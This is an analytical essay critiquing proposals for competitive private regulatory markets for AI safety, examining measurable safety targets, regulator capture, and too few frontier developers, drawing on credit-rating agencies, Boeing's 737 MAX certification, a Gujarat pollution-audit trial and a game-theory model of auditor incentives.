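# Critiques of AI regulatory markets: capture, accountability and the race to the bottom

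## The proposal, and the difficulty of setting measurable safety targets

In a regulatory market, a government sets the results it wants from an industry, licenses competing private regulators to achieve them, and requires every company in the industry to hire one. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have proposed such markets for regulating artificial intelligence. The private regulators, which may be for-profit or nonprofit, set requirements for the companies that hire them, monitor those companies and can penalise them. The government oversees the regulators.

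Hadfield introduced the general model in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*. She and Clark applied it to AI in a December 2019 preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. They circulated a rewritten version in 2023 and expanded it into *Regulatory Markets* (2026), an article in the law journal *Jurimetrics*. Both authors have ties to companies that their scheme would regulate. Clark was at OpenAI when the preprint came out and is now at Anthropic. Hadfield's curriculum vitae (2026) lists a role as senior policy advisor to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, a current part-time research post at Google and, since 2025, an advisory role at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes a related scheme. These ties are relevant because one objection to the proposal concerns the influence of the large AI companies.

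Hadfield and Clark start from two failings in existing AI regulation. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislators lack the knowledge to write detailed technical requirements for systems whose behaviour even the developers cannot fully predict. Governments therefore leave the detail to industry standards bodies, which creates the second failing, the democratic deficit. Private engineers end up making political choices, such as what counts as discrimination by a hiring algorithm. The standards bodies do not solve the technical problem either. A 2023 international standard for managing AI requires a business to adopt objectives such as fairness, but leaves the business to decide what fairness requires of its systems. Hadfield and Clark want a market in order to attract investment. They argue that if AI companies had to buy regulation, engineers and venture capital would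 move into building tools that test and control AI.

### How the market works

The government first sets outcome targets, which are results that a private regulator must achieve among its clients. A target can be a number, such as a ceiling on the accident rate of self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Would-be regulators then apply for a licence and must show that their approach achieves the target. The government licenses several in each field, and every company in the field must sign a contract with one. This contract and powers granted by the government give the private regulator its authority to impose requirements and collect fines. Companies compare regulators before choosing one, and can switch later.

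Private regulators are free to choose their methods. They may write rules and send inspectors, but Hadfield and Clark hope for more inventive approaches. A regulator of self-driving cars might collect data directly from the vehicles, use machine learning to spot behaviour that makes accidents more likely, and even modify the vehicles' algorithms. The government audits the results among each regulator's clients. A regulator that misses its targets may have new conditions placed on its licence, or have the licence suspended or revoked. A company whose contract with its licensed regulator is in good standing is also in good standing with the government, as Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (forthcoming in *PNAS*).

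In ordinary performance-based regulation, a government sets a result and each company works out how to reach it. Hadfield and Clark would give that work to the private regulator, and the government would hold the regulator to the result. In American finance, a private regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, already writes and enforces rules for securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But it has no competitors, and Hadfield considers competition essential for AI because someone still has to invent the methods of regulation, and she expects rival regulators to invest in developing them.

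Hadfield and Clark say, as they did in 2019, that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency and not on quality, by which they mean how well a regulator achieves public goals. They reason that a regulator must show the government that it achieves the target to keep its licence, so a company choosing among licensed regulators has only price and convenience left to compare.

The claim depends on whether the government can see if a regulator's clients meet the target. If it can, a regulator that saves money by testing less will fail its audit and lose all its clients at once, so only savings that leave safety intact are worth making. If it cannot, the regulator that tests less is cheaper and, as far as anyone can tell, just as good, so regulators that compete on cost end up competing by lowering quality.

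Critics object to the scheme on five grounds. Private regulators may be captured by the large AI companies whose fees keep them in business. They may compete for clients by being more lenient than their rivals, in a race to the bottom. Private firms would still decide how much risk the public must bear, so the democratic deficit might persist. The market may support too few regulators for real competition. And nobody may be able to measure the safety results by which the government would judge the regulators. Hadfield and Clark's answer to the worries about capture and leniency depends on such measurement, because they expect the government to check results and take licences away from regulators that fall short.

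### The example of bioweapon risk

Hadfield and Clark work through one case involving frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The policy goal is to reduce the risk that people use these models to make biological weapons. The regulatory service is red teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harm. Hadfield and Clark chose it partly because a market for it already exists. Developers hire outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and in 2023 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to examine how its systems might speed up work on biological weapons.

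Under the plan, the government would announce when it expected to license red-teaming companies and the date by which every developer of a frontier model, open or closed, must have a paid contract with one. It would then appoint an expert group to judge the applicants. The group would ask whether a company's work justifies "high confidence" that a model is "not vulnerable" to attackers using "state-of-the-art" methods to get help that would raise non-state actors' ability to produce listed bioterror agents above a baseline. The experts would define "high confidence", "not vulnerable" and "state-of-the-art" themselves and keep revising the definitions. They could give early guidance to likely applicants, rule on the first batch, and then re-examine the licensees, perhaps quite often at first.

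The outcome target is therefore a principle that requires experts to have a certain degree of confidence. For self-driving cars, by contrast, accidents are frequent enough to count. Hadfield suggests that governments could require autonomous vehicles to have lower accident rates than human drivers. If one regulator's clients drive 50 million miles and have one crash per million miles, while a rival regulator's clients drive as far and have two per million, the government will see about 50 crashes against about 100. Chance hardly ever produces a gap that large.

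The same method fails for catastrophes. Suppose that each client of a careful regulator has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of contributing to a biological attack, and each client of a careless regulator has a one-in-a-hundred chance. If each regulator has five clients, the careful one has a 98% chance of going four years without any client contributing to an attack, and the careless one has an 82% chance. These numbers are invented, but better ones would not help much, because by the time there had been enough attacks to tell the two regulators apart, the government would already have failed to prevent them.

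Regulators of older hazardous industries face the same difficulty. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a report by an expert committee of the American Transportation Research Board, observes that the effectiveness of safety rules is hard to assess when the failures they aim to prevent are rare. The committee drew on case studies of two high-hazard industries in four countries. According to a summary in The Regulatory Review (2017), it found that rules about how firms manage risk can be valuable for such dangers, though they do not require a demonstrable drop in major incidents. The committee also considered counting near misses, since disasters are too rare to measure. According to the full report from the National Academies Press, such data may help regulators monitor safety but may not track the risk of major incidents closely enough to support an enforceable requirement.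 For AI, Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, likewise favour regulating how companies manage risk, because they consider fixed barriers unrealistic for this technology.

If that is right, the expert group in the bioweapon example will judge methods, because it has no attacks to count. It can look at how a red-teaming company chooses its testers, what attacks they try and how much time they get. Hadfield and Clark insist that the group would focus on outcomes, but they also describe it evaluating the licensees' systems and technology along with their performance. Private regulators were brought in because governments lacked expertise, and a government needs much of that same expertise to judge methods. A panel that licenses methods it recognises may also turn away unfamiliar ones, even though the market exists to produce new methods.

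### From principles to metrics

Hadfield and Clark reply that the principle is only the starting point. They expect the expert group to add further qualitative requirements or specific metrics as it sees more applicants and results.

Safety metrics can be set quickly, but they may miss important risks. One Chinese standard requires developers to build test banks of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Anyone with the questions can check the result, but it covers only the questions in the bank. A model could pass and still help an attacker who finds an unusual way to ask. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) is a theoretical study of how to enforce AI rules on companies that know more than the regulator. It warns that even a rule that perfectly separates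 compliant from non-compliant companies would lend false legitimacy to weak standards if it relied on a badly chosen proxy for the regulator's real concern.

Hadfield and Clark come close to a better metric when they discuss drones. They suggest that governments could stress-test a private regulator's procedures by trying to break into the algorithms or data those procedures protect. A government could test frontier models in a similar way, by having a separate team attack models that a private regulator had cleared and counting how often the team extracted dangerous help. Rival regulators might join in, since Hadfield and Clark expect competitors to watch one another and expose cheating. This count would measure each regulator's work without waiting for a catastrophe.

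A target based on government attempts to break a model would still leave two gaps. Unless the government's attackers were at least as good as private ones, their failure to break the model would prove little. The result would also measure how well the model resists attack rather than the chance that a group builds a weapon. Hadfield's target addresses that chance by requiring that a model not increase the risk of a non-state actor being able to develop a bioweapon beyond the risk from existing non-AI tools and methods.

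Her wording does solve the problem of inconsistent baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of current practice, reports that developers increasingly speak of marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to some baseline, but that they use different baselines. A company that compares its model with rival models already on sale can find very little added risk even when the whole field has become more dangerous. A government would prevent this by fixing the baseline at non-AI methods, which requires no new science.

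Measuring the added risk is harder. The same review finds that developers usually rely on capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger safeguards, instead of directly estimating how likely or severe the harm would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's published safety policy at 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance in fully numerical terms. The policy defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it attached no probability to any specific risk. This may reflect reluctance as well as inability. A government that wanted a numerical bioweapon target could not copy one from that policy.

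Hadfield argues more generally that governments can judge performance even when they do not know the right technology for achieving it. This is convincing for vehicles, because a transport agency can count crashes without understanding the software. It is less convincing for bioweapon risk because, as she says in the same paper, red-teaming methods are largely ad hoc and keep shifting, and AI has nothing like the settled science that tells drug companies which risks to test for and how to run the trials. She wants private regulators to help build that science, but the government needs some of it beforehand to decide which of them deserve a licence. This problem need not be permanent, since early licences could rest on expert judgement and later ones on better measurements. But the assurance that regulators compete only on cost would be weakest in the first years.

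People sympathetic to the idea have noticed the same gap. In April 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto centre that Hadfield had directed until the year before, convened 33 experts to work out how to put regulatory markets into practice. The institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* reports that they found the foundations in place, but concluded that governments still needed clear goals for safe AI, more technical expertise and more responsive processes for overseeing private regulators. The proposal relies heavily on outcome targets, yet it was in its fifth year without an agreed set of them. The experts also wanted a licensing system, insurance arrangements, and pilot projects to refine the tools for licensing and evaluation.

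Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a February 2026 workshop in Paris where Hadfield gave the keynote. Panelists there said that the path from qualitative assessment to quantitative measurement was better than it had ever been. They also said that typical evaluations try a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge over conversations of hundreds of turns, and that evaluators tend to test for harms they already know about. The second weakness seems to me more serious for a safety target for bioweapons, which has to cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

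The reply therefore succeeds in part. Where harms are frequent, as on the roads, regulators can turn a principle into a number that measures what the public cares about. For bioweapons, they can measure how well a system resists attack, but experts must then judge what that implies about the actual danger. This would still improve on present practice, in which developers set the criteria for judging their own safety work, though it would be closer to accrediting good testers than to enforcing an outcome.

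### Too few companies to regulate

Even a perfect metric would not by itself produce competition among regulators. In their 2026 article, Hadfield and Clark concede that a competitive market of regulators will be difficult to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI. Unless a regulator has several clients and risks losing them, it has little reason to keep investing in better methods. They made the same concession in 2019 in nearly the same words, but their worked example then was commercial drones. In 2026 it is frontier models, the field where the concession most weakens their proposal.

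In December 2026 three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest public models. A government could set a lower threshold to include Meta and Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which would bring the number to seven or more. Seven clients might support two or three regulators. With only three clients, one of two regulators would have a single client and could hardly survive losing it. If the government revoked one regulator's licence, the other would have a monopoly, so the government would hesitate to revoke either.

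Hadfield and Clark's remedies for weak competition among regulators are poorly suited to frontier AI. Capping regulators' market share and making it easier to switch between them redistributes clients without adding any. Hadfield and Clark also argue that a global market would give regulators more scale, which makes sense for facial recognition, where many firms sell in many countries. But the leading frontier developers already sell across much of the world, so a regulator licensed in a second country will mostly find the same developers there.

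A more promising route is for red-teaming companies to earn much of their income by testing the products that many other businesses build on top of frontier models. A company with that income could survive the loss of a frontier client and could spread the cost of its research. That income is not yet available. Panelists at the Fathom workshop said that demand for independent assurance was still too weak and that venture capitalists were hesitant to invest. Compulsory purchase would raise demand, but a duty that covered only frontier developers would create just three to seven customers. With so few customers, the government's audits would also be less informative, because a regulator with one or two developers as clients would clear only a few models a year, too few to distinguish careful testing from luck.

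## When the inspected firm pays the inspector: credit ratings, Boeing and factory audits

A private regulator would depend on the companies it oversees for fees and for most of its information about their systems, and its employees might want to work for them later. Some of these ties already exist in frontier AI. Beth Barnes, who founded the testing group METR, used to work at OpenAI, and Hadfield and Clark hope that more engineers will leave AI companies to start regulators, because these engineers know the technology best. Even without bribery, a regulator that needs a client's goodwill can repeatedly give it the benefit of the doubt, until the regulator is captured and serves the client better than the public.

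A regulator can be captured even if it has no rivals, but a race to the bottom requires competition. It starts when a company leaves a strict regulator for a lenient one, and the strict one has to relax or lose business. Hadfield and Clark want companies to be able to switch easily so that regulators stay efficient. But a regulator loses the same fee whether a company leaves because the regulator is wasteful or because it is thorough.

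Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might collaborate with their clients to cheat on the government's goals. Their main defence against this is the threat that a regulator would lose its licence.

### How likely must revocation be?

Suppose a regulator can gain $2 million by going easy on its clients, and its licence is worth $20 million in future profits. Leniency is profitable only if the chance of losing the licence is below 10%, because a 10% chance of losing $20 million is an expected loss of $2 million.

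The government can revoke the licence only if it notices the leniency and is willing to act. If it notices three times in ten and acts on a quarter of those, the chance of revocation is 7.5%, and leniency is still profitable. Milder penalties can deter better if governments use them more readily. A suspension that costs the regulator $5 million and follows half of all cases of leniency has an expected cost of $2.5 million.

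The value of the licence matters as much as the chance of losing it. If new rivals cut the regulator's future profits to $5 million, the chance of revocation has to exceed 40% to deter cheating. Becker and Milbourn (2009), in *Reputation and competition*, trace an older version of this argument, about reputation, to the economists Klein and Leffler. A seller whose customers cannot judge quality in advance will still supply good quality if the future profits from a good reputation exceed the immediate gain from cheating. Competition reduces those profits, so it can lower quality.

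Becker and Milbourn also describe an opposing theory, by Hörner, in which competition raises quality because disappointed customers can go elsewhere. That theory assumes the customer wants quality. A private regulator's customer is the company it inspects, and the public, which does want quality, cannot switch regulators. The government would have to act in place of the disappointed customer by revoking licences.

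### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Clark and Hadfield discussed them at length in their 2019 preprint as a warning for their own proposal. At first investors paid for the ratings, and the American government had no part in them. In the 1930s the government began using ratings in its rules for banks, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied capital requirements for brokers to ratings from agencies it recognised. During the 1970s the agencies began charging bond issuers instead of investors. An issuer that wanted to sell to banks or pension funds had to buy a rating from one of a few approved firms, much as an AI company would have to buy regulation under Clark and Hadfield's proposal.

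Issuers could also shop around for the best grade. *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014) discusses a 2007 memorandum in which Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, suggested that competition might penalise quality in ratings instead of promoting it. In 2008 the agencies were downgrading whole classes of mortgage-backed securities from the top grade to junk, and a congressional inquiry blamed them for the financial collapse.

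The best-known evidence on competition comes from another part of the market, corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, grew large enough to challenge Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in most of the transport industry. This uneven growth let Becker and Milbourn compare the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave in industries where Fitch was gaining quickly with those they gave elsewhere. They controlled for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in a given year.

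Where Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings explained less of the variation in bond yields. S&P's ratings also predicted default less accurately. In one specification, firms rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms rated investment grade when Fitch's share was at the 25th percentile, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was at the 75th.

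Becker and Milbourn tested whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where default was hard to predict anyway. Accounting ratios predicted default no worse where Fitch was strong, and Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's profitability or its demand for debt. The result is still in dispute. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the same episode and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Evidence on government bonds is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business,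 which supports Hadfield and Clark's emphasis on oversight.

Moody's and S&P rated practically every corporate bond that Fitch rated, so the Fitch episode also doesn't show issuers abandoning strict agencies. Becker and Milbourn think the loss of future profits may explain the decline, because defaults are rare and an agency's mistakes take years to show. Competition seems to have helped in other markets. Their 2009 draft cites research finding that S&P entered insurance ratings and improved on what A.M. Best had offered as a monopolist, and a study finding that competition reduced bias among stock analysts. But stock analysts earn their money indirectly from the people who use their forecasts, and they usually learn within a year whether they were right. A private regulator of frontier AI would depend on the company it judges for its income, and might never learn whether its judgments about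 catastrophic risks were correct.

### Did the agencies have any oversight?

In their 2026 article, Hadfield and Clark attribute the rating agencies' failure to their protection from lawsuits and the absence of formal government oversight. The second claim is inaccurate for the time of the crisis, because the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 had created a registration system, required agencies to report regularly to the SEC, and let the SEC suspend an agency that lacked the resources to produce ratings with integrity. The SEC began granting registrations in 2007. Clark and Hadfield had described this law in their earlier preprint, so the article simplifies their own account.

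But the correction only slightly weakens their argument. The 2006 act barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so the government gained the power to inspect the agencies but not to demand accurate ratings. A regulatory market would instead let regulators choose their methods and hold them accountable for results.

In 2010, after the crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created an Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC and required it to examine every registered agency each year. The examinations do find conflicts of interest. An SEC staff report (2025) describes a senior sales employee at one small agency who discussed with an analyst the need to act on numerous ratings. The agency then called an unscheduled meeting to do so. The staff also thought that another small agency's performance system rewarded analysts for speed without regard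 to quality. But the ban on judging the substance of ratings remains, and the staff do not assess whether any agency's ratings are reliable. Clark and Hadfield add that the office cannot bring enforcement cases itself and that its public reports do not identify agencies that break the rules.

The rating agencies are therefore a poor test of the full proposal, since no government has held them to an outcome target. They show what can happen when a government makes private judgements compulsory and does not check them. They also show that measurable results are not enough, since Congress barred the SEC from judging ratings by defaults, which anyone can count. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their model cannot create political will where a government lacks it.

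### Regulators too big to lose

At the end of 2023, according to the SEC, S&P had issued 50% of all outstanding ratings from registered agencies, Moody's 32% and Fitch 12%. The other seven agencies shared the remaining 6%. Over 16 years of registration, the combined share of the three largest had fallen only slightly, from 98.8% in 2007 to 94%. Government bonds, which make up three-quarters of all ratings, exaggerate the concentration, but without them the three still held 79%.

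If the SEC revoked S&P's registration, half of these ratings would lose their official standing. Investors and insurers whose rules refer to them would need replacements, which no other agency could supply quickly. Clark and Hadfield concede that this dependence makes the threat of removal hard to believe. Congress tried to reduce this dependence in 2010 by telling federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their regulations, as UNSW's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* explains. However, insurers still commonly use ratings to work out how much capital they must hold.

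Egan-Jones was the first rating agency to lose its recognised status. The SEC revoked its registration for asset-backed and government securities in January 2013, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026). The SEC had accused the company of lying in its application, as *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC* reported, so the case was not about inaccurate ratings. Egan-Jones kept its registration for corporate bonds. The SEC could remove it from the other two markets without disrupting them because it was so small. Even in 2023, it had issued fewer than 1% of all outstanding ratings.

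Hadfield and Clark propose limiting each regulator's share of the market to prevent dominance. A cap would make the threat of revocation more believable, because the remaining regulators could absorb the clients of one that lost its licence. But a cap also reduces the value of each licence, so regulators have less to lose. In the earlier illustration, a 2% chance of revocation would be enough to deter a dominant regulator with a $100 million licence, yet the government might never dare to revoke it. A government would want enough regulators that the market could manage without one of them, and would want each to earn enough to fear losing its licence. Frontier AI may have too few clients to provide both.

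A regulator with few clients is also more likely to be captured, because each one supplies a large part of its income. The SEC bars a credit rating agency from rating a client that provides 10% or more of its yearly revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reported that the SEC refused Egan-Jones a temporary exemption in March 2026. Under such a rule, a regulator funded entirely by client fees would need at least eleven clients. With three to seven frontier developers in the market, every regulator would break the rule unless most of its income came from other work.

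Hadfield and Clark also expect rival regulators to watch each other and expose cheating. A strict regulator has reason to complain when a lenient one takes its clients. That incentive fades once most regulators have relaxed their standards, because a complaint would invite the government to examine the complainer too. Rivals also need to see each other's work. Bond ratings are mostly public and defaults become public, but a red-teaming company's findings may contain trade secrets and dangerous information. A government that wanted rivals to act as watchdogs would have to give them access to one another's test results, or at least reward them for finding flaws in a model that another regulator had cleared.

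### Boeing and the inspectors on its payroll

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that Boeing had added and documented poorly forced the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing itself.

Clark and Hadfield describe how that delegation changed. Until 2004 the FAA appointed individual engineers inside aviation companies to check particular products. Their companies paid them, but they reported directly to the FAA. Under the later system the FAA approves a whole unit within the company, and the unit picks its own staff, who answer to company managers. After the crashes, journalists reported that Boeing managers had discouraged employees from raising safety problems with the software.

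The FAA was meant to supervise the unit through spot checks. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that one FAA inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing manufacturing work on the agency's behalf, had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. Oversight focused on checklists and minor paperwork errors instead of the systems most critical to safety. The agency's model for deciding how many inspectors each office needed left out the office that oversaw Boeing. Money was only part of the problem. A 2012 investigation had supported complaints that FAA managers overrode their own staff's attempts to hold Boeing to account, including a recommendation to remove an administrator of Boeing's unit.

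Clark and Hadfield reply that a regulatory market would give this work to an independent company. They imagine aircraft makers spinning out a safety firm that the FAA would hold to a goal, such as guaranteeing that typical pilots can learn to fly a new aircraft within a day of study. Its engineers would not take orders from a manager who wanted the aircraft approved quickly. This is an improvement, because objecting can end an employee's career but puts only one of an independent firm's contracts at risk. But the improvement is smaller the more the firm depends on that contract. If Boeing supplied most of the safety firm's income, the firm's own managers would have reason to put the same pressure on its engineers.

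Independent inspectors would also not fix a weak FAA. Hadfield and Clark argue that a government can more easily oversee perhaps five or ten regulators than, say, 1,000 companies. This makes sense for something like AI in hiring, which thousands of employers may use. However, the government would still have to examine some of the companies to know whether the regulators are doing their jobs. In frontier AI the advantage nearly disappears, because two or three regulators would oversee only three to seven developers.

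### Changing who hires the auditor

The clearest evidence that the way auditors are paid affects their honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories must hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial run with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. False readings clustered just below the legal limit.

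For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. These plants then cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them.

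Auditors in Gujarat had usually charged less than the researchers' estimate of what a proper audit cost, and plants got reports that kept them out of trouble. This bears on Hadfield and Clark's hope that regulators will compete on cost without lowering quality. The state could already revoke dishonest auditors' certification, but that didn't solve the problem because under the usual system it seldom learned who they were.

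In the Dodd-Frank Act, reproduced in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), Congress told the SEC to consider a similar remedy for credit ratings: a system that would stop issuers of complex securities from choosing the agency for their first rating. The SEC compared that system with two alternatives in a December 2012 study and recommended a roundtable as the next step, according to the law firm Orrick, and issuers still choose their agencies.

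Adopting all the Gujarat reforms would stop companies from choosing their regulator, and a regulatory market depends on that choice. If the government assigned regulators at random and set their fees, no company could leave a wasteful regulator, and a regulator with a cheaper or better method would win no extra clients. Hadfield and Clark rely on the prospect of winning clients to attract investors. Random assignment would also suit a private regulator less well than a pollution auditor, who takes standard measurements and leaves. A regulator that had built monitoring tools into one company's vehicles would lose much of that investment if the government sent it to another company the next year.

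With back-checks, an AI company could still choose and pay its own regulator, but false reports would be easier to detect. The trial did not measure how much back-checks achieve alone, because it introduced them together with random assignment and central payment. Government attacks on cleared models would serve as the back-checks, provided that officials picked the models and assigned the attackers at random, so that neither the company nor its regulator chose who checked the regulator's work. Central payment alone would do less, because a regulator that earns a fixed fee per client still has a reason to attract clients by being lenient.

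Back-checks worked in Gujarat partly because an engineer could return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. If a second red team breaks into a model that the first team cleared, that proves the model was vulnerable, but the first team may have been either careless or unlucky. The government would need to see repeated failures before it could fairly revoke an inspector's licence.

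## A mathematical model of whether private regulators would invest in finding danger

A private regulator can do poor work even if no client has captured it and no rival is undercutting it. Finding dangers in a new AI system takes expensive staff and tools. If the government cannot tell which regulators have invested in them, a regulator makes more money by not investing. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) built a mathematical model of this problem in Clark and Hadfield's proposal and asked how a government could pay regulators so that they would invest.

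They used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when its members copy those who are doing better. The players do not need to work out the best strategy in advance. A revised version appeared in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* as Bova et al. (2024), *Both eyes open*. It calls the regulators auditors, keeps the main results and adds an appendix that varies the assumptions.

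### Why companies skip safety

The model has 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator first chooses to be high quality, at a cost of 1, or low quality, at no cost. In the main simulations a high-quality regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and a low-quality one has no chance. The companies see this choice before making their own. A company can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a high-quality regulator.

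In the model, pairs of companies race to reach a new AI capability first, which brings a large prize. Skipping safety makes a company faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. In the main example, an unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 60% risk of disaster. If the regulators are low quality, then by the model's formulas two safe companies earn an average of 49 each, while two unsafe ones earn 30 each. But a safe company that races an unsafe one loses the prize and ends up at −1, because it has still paid for safety. Companies that cannot count on their rivals to be safe therefore learn to be unsafe.

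The dilemma zone is the range of risks in which society would prefer companies to be safe but they choose not to be. If skipping safety makes a company s times as fast, the zone runs from a risk of about 1 − 1/s to about 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the model treats the extra speed as worth the risk, and above 78% companies choose safety without any regulation. (Bova and colleagues print the inequalities the other way round, which contradicts their own statement that high risks make companies safe.)

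A high-quality regulator can change what companies do inside the zone by slowing any unsafe company it catches to half the speed of a safe one. A safe company facing an unsafe rival then earns 39 on average, but would earn at most about 25 if it were unsafe too. Safety is therefore the better choice, but only if regulators find it worth paying for high quality.

### Three ways to pay a regulator

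Bova and colleagues consider a government that pays regulators for each company they oversee. The table gives a regulator's profit under three payment schemes when the payment is 1.2. In each cell, the first number is for a high-quality regulator and the second for a low-quality one.

| Companies' behaviour | Flat payment | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
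| Always unsafe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| Safe only under high quality | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

Every regulator receives the same flat payment, so the low-quality one always earns 1 more than the high-quality one. A larger payment would not help, because it would raise both profits equally.

A regulator earns a bounty only when it catches an unsafe company, so the government pays only for tools that work. If companies are always unsafe, a high-quality regulator catches 60% of them and expects to earn 0.72, which is less than its cost of 1. A bounty above 1.67 would make the investment profitable until companies saw that their regulator was good and became safe. The regulator would then have nobody to catch and would lose 1, however large the bounty. It would stop investing, and companies that were safe only because of it would become unsafe again.

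Under a vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator but takes the payment back from any that missed unsafe behaviour. Suppose that companies are safe only under a high-quality regulator. That regulator has nothing to miss, so it keeps the payment and earns 0.2. A low-quality regulator misses unsafe companies, loses the payment and earns nothing. Investing in high quality is therefore worthwhile as long as the payment exceeds the cost of 1. The threshold rises if a low-quality regulator catches some unsafe companies. If it caught half of them, the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

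Vigilant incentives favour high-quality regulators only when companies respond to the quality of regulation. If companies are always safe, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 without doing anything. If companies are always unsafe, even a high-quality regulator misses too many of them to break even.

Hadfield and Clark's scheme resembles a vigilant incentive, because a regulator keeps earning fees until the government finds that its clients have missed the target. But their regulators can also collect fines, which would work as bounties if the regulators kept the money.

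### A government that finds only some failures

Bova and colleagues assume that the government discovers all the unsafe behaviour that regulators miss. Suppose instead, in an extension that is not in their paper, that the government discovers only a fraction q of it. A low-quality regulator whose clients are unsafe then expects to earn 1.2 × (1 − q), while a high-quality regulator still earns 0.2. High quality is more profitable only if the payment times q exceeds 1. With a payment of 1.2, the government must discover more than 83% of misses. If it discovers half of them, the payment must exceed 2, and if it discovers a tenth, the payment must exceed 10.

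If a regulator also had to pay a fine of 5 for each discovered miss, the government would need to discover only about 16% of misses. Losing a licence could have the same effect as a fine. With large enough penalties, the government could rely on spot checks, which helps to answer the objection that a government able to find every dangerous model would not need private regulators.

However, the penalties must not fall on regulators that did everything they could. Bova et al. simulate a penalty for auditors who fail to prevent a disaster, and find that a high penalty eliminates low-quality auditing for all but the lowest risks. They warn that nobody might enter the market if careful auditors also faced large fines.

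The government also needs a way to discover misses. Bova et al. expect it to monitor AI incidents, but recognise that successful deterrence would leave few incidents to learn from. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) addresses a similar problem among people who label data with the help of AI. As the AI becomes more accurate, paying people for accuracy stops motivating effort, so the paper proposes basing pay on a special kind of audit.

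A government could try something similar by giving regulators models in which it had planted a known flaw. A regulator that had stopped looking would fail this test even if every real model was safe, so it could no longer earn 1.2 for doing nothing. This would be difficult to arrange because developers would probably have to help build the flawed models without warning their regulators.

### What happened in the simulations

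In the simulations, regulators and companies copy more successful peers and very occasionally try a new strategy. Bova and colleagues calculate how much time the market spends in each combination of strategies in the long run. With a bounty of 1.2, no regulator invests, and companies in the dilemma zone stay unsafe. This is a weak test of bounties, because investing loses money at that level even when every company is unsafe. Bova and colleagues say that spending more on bounties would not reduce risk.

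With a vigilant incentive of 1.2, many regulators in the dilemma zone invest, which keeps companies safe, but this state is not permanent. Under a high-quality regulator, companies that are always safe do exactly as well as companies that are safe only when watched, so either strategy can spread by chance. If most companies become always safe, regulators can earn more by cutting their spending, and unsafe behaviour then returns.

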